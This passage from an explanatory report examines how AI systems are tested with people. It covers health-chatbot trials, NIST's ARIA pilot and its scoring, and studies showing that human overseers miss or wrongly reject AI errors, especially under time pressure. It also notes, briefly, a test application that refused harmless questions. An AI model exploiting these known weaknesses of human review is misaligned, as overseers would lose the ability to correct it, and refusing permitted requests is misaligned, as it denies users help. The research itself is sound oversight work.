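Better simulations may be possible, and Transluce has tried to build one using patterns from real chats. But a developer can't know that a simulation is good enough without comparing it with people at least once. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, but not for estimating how common those faults are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test also affects how often health AI appears to misjudge urgency. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which format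 best predicts what people do.

### Old models and imagined illnesses

The trial ran from August to October 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times that it has since phased out the version of ChatGPT used in the trial. It said its newer models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help if users fail mainly because they leave out information. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

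Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, also objected that people may describe their own health differently from a made-up case. This could have biased the results either way. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and doesn't have to find the answer in a page of text. They also have more reason to take care than a participant earning £2.25. But real patients may be frightened, in pain or embarrassed, which the trial didn't reproduce.

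Two studies from Google have since tested newer systems on people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied an experimental chatbot offered to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The basic version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, asking either the standard questions doctors learn or questions the model chose.

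The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the AI's five suggestions included the one that the participant later reported from a doctor or other health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the basic one. Those that asked standard questions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. This randomised comparison with real patients is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out.

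Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis that the researchers could check. Breda and colleagues found that this group resembled the rest in age, gender, weight and type of illness, but they can't rule out that its members were better at describing their symptoms. They also report that the AI's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so this result compares only skill at interpreting a transcript, not at caring for a patient.

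In the second study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 up to five days before an appointment. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never had to. Afterwards, the same physician corrected any errors with the patient.

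The study had no control group, and its conditions were favourable. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and anyone who couldn't use a computer or whose main language wasn't English. All the patients also had an appointment, so nobody had to decide from the chatbot's advice whether to see a doctor.

Both studies measured whether the right diagnosis was on the AI's list. In the Oxford trial, the equivalent figure was 66% to 73%, the share of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, and more than half of the total loss happened after that point. The newer studies therefore answer the objection about the first loss, and a system may now suggest the right illness far more often. They did not test whether its users then choose the right action.

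Newer models are also still inconsistent in some ways. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on an experiment in which researchers entered identical cases several times. In 42% of the cases, GPT-5 gave the right recommendation on some tries and the wrong one on others. A user who asks only once can't tell which one they got. GPT-5 is no longer the newest model, so the figure may have improved.

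*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on symptom checking mostly measured what people thought of chatbots or intended to do, and rarely observed what they did. More studies of this kind may not help. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Bean works, compares user testing with clinical trials of medicines. Following that comparison, the missing trial would randomly assign people to a current chatbot that interviews them, the same chatbot without the interview, or a search engine, and score where they went for care.

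### NIST's three-level pilot

The Oxford researchers added their exam and simulation tests later to help explain the human results, whereas NIST built a comparison of methods into its ARIA programme from the start. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme tests each application with fixed prompts, red teaming and a field test.

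*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: describing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. The tasks are harmless substitutes for riskier ones. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a system must withhold, a recipe that ignores someone's diet represents failures such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents any confident false statement.

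NIST's (2025) testing materials show how much the three levels differ. The fixed prompts for the meal planner were eight messages about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, asking for versions that were vegetarian, cheap, nut-free, safe for someone with coeliac disease or as raw as possible. Red teamers tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients, or to make the application withhold food advice it should have given. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet and preferences, chatted for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire.

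During the pilot, seven trained annotators also read 508 conversations and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application did what its maker claimed and whether it broke a guardrail. The published scores include no AI grading.

### How NIST builds the score

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's measure, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), as a tree with individual answers at the bottom and one number at the top. NIST first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and combines the answers to each question. It then averages the questions separately for annotators and users, except that it takes the median of the field testers' ratings. The score for each level of testing is the average of the annotators' and users' scores. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good result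 at one level can't make up for a bad one at another.

These are the results for one meal planner, which Greenberg and colleagues call Model C:

| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' score | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |
| Users' score | none | 3.05 | 2.03 |
| Score for the level | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The overall score is 6.30, which comes entirely from the fixed prompts because NIST took the highest of the three levels. Averaging them would have given about 4.2. On the fixed prompts, the planner scored 9.00 out of 10 for not working as claimed and 7.00 for replies that didn't reflect the request.

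This is the opposite of the Oxford result, since the planner looked worst when no ordinary user was involved. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the planner may handle automated single messages badly, or the fixed prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because the annotators' score also fell, from 6.30 on the fixed prompts to 3.56 in the field test. The other two are plausible, and the sample of fixed prompts was small enough that a few bad replies could change the score a lot.

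Annotators and users did disagree about the field test itself. The annotators gave the planner 7.42 for low-value information and 5.12 for out-of-date information, while the users' score for dissatisfaction was only 1.67. Someone who gets a recipe they like may not mind some padding or know that a piece of advice is out of date. But users were harsher than annotators in the field test of the television guide, giving it 5.00 compared with 3.58. They rated the guide as unhelpful and incomplete, which may be easier to judge for the person who wanted the information.

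Field testers and annotators may have disagreed on one score for the television guide because they answered different questions. Field testers gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking guardrails. Withholding permitted information also breaks a guardrail, but NIST's questionnaire asked field testers only about spoilers. A guide that revealed no spoilers but refused harmless questions would correctly get a perfect score from field testers and a poor one from annotators. NIST plans to align the two sets of questions in future rounds.

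The television guide's overall score also depends on using the median. Its users' five ratings were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, with a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field test score would drop from 4.29 to 3.46, and the overall score would be 3.55, which comes from red teaming. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who saw only the overall score would reach a different conclusion about where the guide needed work depending on which was used. That is a good reason to publish the whole tree, as NIST did.

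### What the pilot can't show

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the applications. Each published tree covers a different model on a different task, and the researchers didn't estimate the uncertainty in any of the trees. They collected ratings from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. With 19 people, a measured share near 50% could be off by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 600 responses in the Oxford trial.

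Equal weighting is another weakness. In the annotators' average, a recipe that breaks someone's dietary restrictions counts as much as one with too much padding, although only the first could put someone in hospital. NIST says it will explore weights. It also chose which questions to include in the score after testing ended, which leaves more room for choices that happen to suit the results. It suggests choosing them in advance in later rounds.

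The pilot also measured opinions and intentions more than actions. People reported on the questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. The pilot had no control group, so the scores can't show whether people would have planned a better meal with a cookbook. On both points, the Oxford trial is the better model for a company deciding whether to release a system. ARIA's advantage is that it shows whether different kinds of test give consistent results for the same application, and for the meal planner they didn't.

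### A field test for the shop

The shop could combine the two designs in its two-week trial of the refund assistant. It would randomly assign 300 volunteers to the assistant and 300 to the staff, then count how many in each group returned the right item to the right address in time and received the right refund. With groups this size, the difference in success rates would be uncertain by about eight percentage points, so the trial could detect a serious problem but not a slight one.

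For each failure in the assistant's group, the shop should also record whether the customer left out necessary facts, the assistant gave a wrong answer, or the customer didn't follow a correct one. Suppose 270 of the 300 customers get a correct answer but only 180 complete the return properly. A more accurate model could help at most 30 people, while clearer instructions could help up to 90. The shop might put the deadline and address at the top of the reply, or send a pre-addressed label. If customers are leaving out facts instead, the assistant can ask for the order number and date before discussing refunds.

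The shop can try each of these changes on simulated customers first, then check whether the cases they found difficult were the ones that real customers got wrong. Testing advice about faulty heaters needs more care, because a volunteer who follows a bad answer could get hurt. The shop can give volunteers a written scenario, as in Oxford, or have an employee watch the conversation live and step in if necessary, as the physicians in Boston were ready to do.

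## Do human overseers notice wrong outputs?

When the refund assistant proposes a refund above $200, an employee has to approve it. To stop a wrong refund, she has to attend to the proposal instead of clicking through it, suspect that it may be wrong, find evidence of the error, judge that evidence accurately, and correct the decision.

An assistant might propose a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. An employee with forty approvals waiting may not read the proposal. If she reads it, she may suspect nothing, because the order number is valid and the reason sounds plausible. If she suspects fraud, she may check only the customer's name and address, which are correct, and not the payment history. If she opens the payment history, she may mistake the earlier refund for the one she is approving. If she realises that the shop has already refunded the order, she may still approve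 the second refund because she assumes the assistant knows of an exception.

The shop's records would show the same approval each time, but the remedies differ. Reminding her to concentrate won't help if she has been carefully checking the wrong record.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Researchers first described *automation bias*, the tendency to follow wrong automated recommendations, in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the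 figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Overseers can also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. He attributed the lack of improvement to "automation neglect", the tendency to underweight AI outputs.

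People sometimes reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this both among the general public, who rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and among people at West Point, the US Military Academy, who rejected it 44.4% of the time.

Testers therefore have to measure both how often overseers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. An employee can get a perfect catch rate (the share of errors that overseers find and correct) by rejecting every refund, or avoid turning away any honest customer by approving every refund. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't help either, because the count doesn't show whether they agreed with the right recommendations.

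Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of all cases, made up of 20.8% where it was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong. They made the right decision about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by following the AI every time.

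Some participants also saw how the AI had reached its advice. Those who saw the most followed correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the conclusion. They also rejected less of the wrong advice, 35% compared with 44%, though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right and they agreed with it more. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed that they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

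The rarer wrong refunds are at the shop, the larger the share of the employee's mistakes that will be rejections of correct refunds rather than approvals of wrong ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that assesses teaching videos by planting errors in its assessments and asking experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose the shop's employee does equally well on 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 50 are wrong. She stops 22 of the wrong ones and approves 28. She also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones, so she makes 123 mistakes, compared with 50 if nobody had checked.

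She may still be worth having, because one of the two mistakes is easier to correct. An honest customer who is wrongly refused can complain and get a second review, but a fraudster who has the money won't ask for one.

### Thirty-six programmers and the errors they missed

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined the steps of oversight one by one. They gave each of 36 programmers six short Python programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it had a visible failure, meaning the code failed the automatic checks and a message explained the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent error, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

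The programmers could read the requirements and the code, try their own examples, edit the code and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They couldn't hand in code that failed the checks, so failures the checks caught were hard to miss.

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract each customer's refunds from their charges, but it silently ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

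The programmers resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

In two further cases, programmers repaired the error without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

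In all but six of the misses, programmers went beyond the compulsory checks. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was doing only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, without considering what in particular might be wrong. In five cases, they produced a result that exposed the error but didn't realise what it meant. In four, they recognised the error but failed to repair it.

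Some errors were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 programmers found an error about refunds, but only one of 12 found an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six errors the researchers planted.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show how much longer a person needs to look to notice one. Programmers who resolved the error also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Counting clicks could therefore be a poor way to measure diligence.

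The programmers resolved 28% of silent errors in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. This suggests that feedback can help, though one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, which people doing ordinary work have less reason to expect.

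A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Both groups are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people. Across the whole study, programmers resolved about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, and it would need to be confirmed in a larger study.

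### High confidence in missed errors

After each task, the programmers rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 missed errors with a rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the error and 4.30 when they resolved it. Their confidence barely changed after they saw their results, averaging 3.94 and 4.22, respectively, in the second round.

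Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 when they resolved the error and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because one programmer's 4 might mean less checking than another's 3.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a program's result. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both.

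Some assertions came with a plain-language explanation, but on average the explanations didn't improve the programmers' judgement. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, yet they raised the programmers' confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

In both studies, people who missed an error usually felt about as sure as people who judged correctly. If the shop's rule were to send a refund for a second review only when the employee feels unsure, that rule would have let through most of the missed errors in these studies.

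### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

The programmers had no reason to think that their agent was getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. Each of the 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with a recommendation from an AI.

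The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recommendations, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

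The trial also tested the popular remedy of having people form their own view before they see the AI's. Half the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half listened, gave their own classification, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers expected the second group to be better at rejecting wrong advice, but it wasn't. In the last block, participants who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

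In the group that formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of those initial views didn't decline significantly over the four blocks. The drop in the accuracy of their final answers therefore came mostly from changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

One possible reason is that their confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate. A physician who hears a murmur has reason to think again if a system with a reported accuracy of 96% disagrees, but that figure described the AI before it started to fail. Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that doing so helps.

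Both kinds of error appeared in this trial. In the first block, participants scored 81% when the AI alone would have scored 90%, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the unassisted physicians. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the other three.

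The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched displays make it hard to tell what caused the results in the last block. The participants also couldn't examine the patient or see other test results, either of which might have helped them catch errors. On the other hand, a busy clinic adds interruptions and time pressure.

### A wrong grade beside the right answers

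Unlike the programmers and physicians, who had to find the evidence of an error themselves, the teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) were given it. In this experiment, published in PNAS Nexus, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work, along with a list showing which of its five answers were correct and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the work had either four correct answers and a fair grade of 8, or one correct answer and a fair grade of 2.

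The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. The work and the grade were the same in both cases, so any difference in how teachers responded had to come from the label. Each teacher then gave a final grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the proposed grade of 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

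When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. The second error is about 14% larger, or 22% larger by the researchers' estimate, which adjusts for differences between the teachers. When the proposed grade was too generous, final grades were off by 1.93 points if teachers thought it came from a colleague and 1.81 if they thought it came from an AI, which was not a significant difference.

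The label's effect was small compared with the errors that remained under either label. Even when the correct answers were marked and the grade was attributed to a colleague, teachers removed only about half of a three-point error on average. They didn't have to look for evidence, so they must have failed at the last two steps, judging and correcting. Some may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8, but the result was similar when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

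Goulas and colleagues suggest that the AI label mattered only for harsh grades because strictness makes an AI seem competent. They calculate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. This explanation is less convincing than the main result. Teachers gave their opinions after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague overall, even in the harsh version.

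Disliking AI didn't stop the teachers from following it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Similarly, a shop that chose its most sceptical employee to approve refunds might not get a more vigilant reviewer. The employee might question an overgenerous refund but let the assistant turn down a customer like the widow, because a refusal looks careful.

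### Oversight in daily work

In experiments, researchers tell participants to check something and watch them do it, but in ordinary work people decide for themselves how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents. All were regular users, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

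The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, agreed on a plan with it, and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. They reviewed the result afterwards, but the volume of code made a full review slow, and they had to check for new problems after each fix.

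Most developers therefore relied on shortcuts. They assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it worked in an area they didn't know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, found that "they looked legit", and released it.

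The second shortcut would have missed the silent errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because that code passed its tests. Trusting an answer more when two different agents agree on it has a similar weakness. In the used-car experiment, the AI judged each car once from photographs and once from its specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two judgements agreed. Participants rejected only 25% of the wrong advice when they could see that the judgements agreed, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see this. Two agents trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

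Developers can have good reasons for these shortcuts. A developer who reads everything an agent writes may save little time by using it, and a quick look may be enough for a throwaway prototype. Some developers read and approved every line when the code would become part of a larger system. The researchers didn't measure errors, so the interviews can't show how many got past either approach. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Newer agents can take on a day's work or more, which leaves much more to review.

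The programming experiment also began with interviews, in which 12 regular AI users described similar habits. One checked an AI's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

### What the overseers could see, and what they knew

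| | What they could see | How often the AI was wrong | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | All the code and requirements, and any tests they chose to run | Silently on a third of tasks, visibly on another third | Resolved 39% of silent errors |
| Physicians | A heart sound, its visual display and brief patient details | 10% of recommendations, rising to 100% | Rejected 58% of wrong recommendations in the last block |
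| Teachers | The student's work, with every answer marked right or wrong | Always, on a single grade | Removed about half of an error that was too harsh |
| Developers at work | Code, plans, test results and the agent's explanations | Not measured | Not measured |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable, because a programmer had to find and repair an error, while a physician only had to choose between two answers and would have rejected half of the wrong recommendations by guessing.

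The programmers and teachers missed errors even though they had the evidence to catch them. The programmers could have exposed every silent error with one well-chosen test, and the teachers only had to count the correct answers. An employee who sees only the refund assistant's summary of a case is worse off than either group, because the summary may leave out the one fact needed to catch a mistake.

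The AI was also wrong far more often in these experiments than most businesses would accept. If the refund assistant makes one mistake in 200 proposals, its overseer could work for days without seeing one. The interviews and, more weakly, the 1 in 11 result suggest that long runs of correct outputs may make her less careful. In that case, she would catch a smaller share of mistakes than the participants did. On the other hand, participants had little at stake, and one programmer said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. An employee who has to answer for lost money may try harder and catch more.

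Expertise helped in some studies but not all. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms shown with wrong suggestions. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no measurable difference, but only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, and few had worked with digital recordings before.

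Programmers who often gave work to agents were no better at finding silent errors than those who rarely did. Among the teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were confident with technology but had no significant effect on the others, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing such subgroups. If the shop has to choose, it should probably assign approvals to someone who knows its returns policy and has dealt with fraud, rather than to whoever uses AI the most.

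## Do overseers have enough time to intervene?

An overseer who can recognise a mistake may still see it too late to stop it. The *time budget* is the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the last moment when anyone can stop it. Within that time, the overseer has to notice the sign, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and act.

Suppose the shop's payment service lets staff cancel a refund within 30 seconds of the assistant issuing it, and a warning appears on the employee's screen if the refund looks unusual. The employee is reading another case, so she takes 12 seconds to notice the warning. She then needs 25 seconds to open the order and see that the shop has already refunded it, 10 to decide that no exception applies, and 3 to press the stop button. This takes 50 seconds in total, so she presses the button 20 seconds after the money has left.

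A better button would save her 3 seconds at most. Even if she decided and acted instantly, she would still need 37 seconds to notice and understand the problem. The shop has to shorten those two steps, perhaps by showing the earlier refund in the warning, or allow more time to cancel the payment. A demonstration of the stop button would not reveal this delay, because the demonstrator already knows which refund is wrong and needs only the 3 seconds it takes to press the button.

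### Two minutes per review

Refunds above $200 aren't paid until the employee approves them, so the time she has for each depends on how many she must review. With 240 in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each. Subtracting an hour of breaks and half an hour of phone calls and questions from colleagues leaves about 98 seconds. The programmers who resolved silent errors spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each task, including repairs. A refund is simpler to check than a computer program, but at that pace 240 reviews would take about 43 hours.

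The average also hides the queue. Suppose requests arrive at random, 30 an hour, and reviews vary in length around an average of s minutes. If ρ is the share of her time that the reviews take up, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she opens a request:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If the employee takes 1.75 minutes per review, she is busy 87.5% of the time and a request waits about 12 minutes. If she takes 9 seconds longer, she is busy 95% of the time and the wait triples to 36 minutes. At two minutes per review, the queue keeps growing. These figures come from a formula that assumes one particular pattern of variation and a long working period, so a single shift will differ. Checking each refund a little more carefully can therefore put her far behind, and if the shop's software releases any refund that nobody has reviewed within half an hour, some will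 go through unchecked.

### What hurrying does to judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who use AI. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with help from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

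The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time switched to agree with a wrong AI estimate. The share of initially correct estimates that changed this way must be higher, because the 560 include some that were wrong at first. In another 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong switched to agree with a correct AI estimate. By this measure, switching did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had the AI's help.

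Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But in those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, the researchers didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance.

There is stronger evidence that experts gave the AI more weight when rushed. If the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the expert's final estimate rose by about 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 with it. On a separate scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance showed a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment,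 gives figures for the overturned judgements alone. Reliance in those cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65, which would help explain the larger errors.

Nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency on a task that experts find hard. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Their experiment therefore resembles the shop's 30-second payment window more than its 240 reviews.

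Time pressure made people follow bad advice more often in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle but could go over the limit. In the table, bad advice means a second-best or wrong recommendation.

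| | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |
| No advice | – | – | 86 s | 44 s |

The change was barely visible in overall scores. For people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 under time pressure, because the AI was usually right. For people without advice, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI therefore helped people most when they were in a hurry, which was also when they were least likely to catch its mistakes.

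Under time pressure, people who gave their own answer first followed bad advice less often, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. In the heart-sound trial, answering first didn't help physicians resist wrong recommendations. The tasks may explain the difference, since participants could check a puzzle answer against the rules on the screen, but physicians had no similar way to check a doubtful heart sound.

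In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and found no significant increase in overreliance with the timer. Participants kept hurrying after the timer disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike. If employees do the same, those who learn to rush approvals during a busy period may keep rushing months later.

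Older research is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The shop can't assume its own staff will respond like pathologists or puzzle solvers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Designers sometimes assume how quickly people will respond instead of measuring it. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. The plane's automation followed fixed rules rather than using AI, but it too depended on people to notice a fault and step in.

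Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if either of two sensors indicated that it was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

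*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions.

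Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore dealt with the nose dropping and the controls growing heavy, but not with the alerts that a faulty sensor also sets off.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced all of them together in October 2018. A sensor reading about 20 degrees too high made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was adjusting itself. The captain cut power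 to the stabiliser's motor, and they flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

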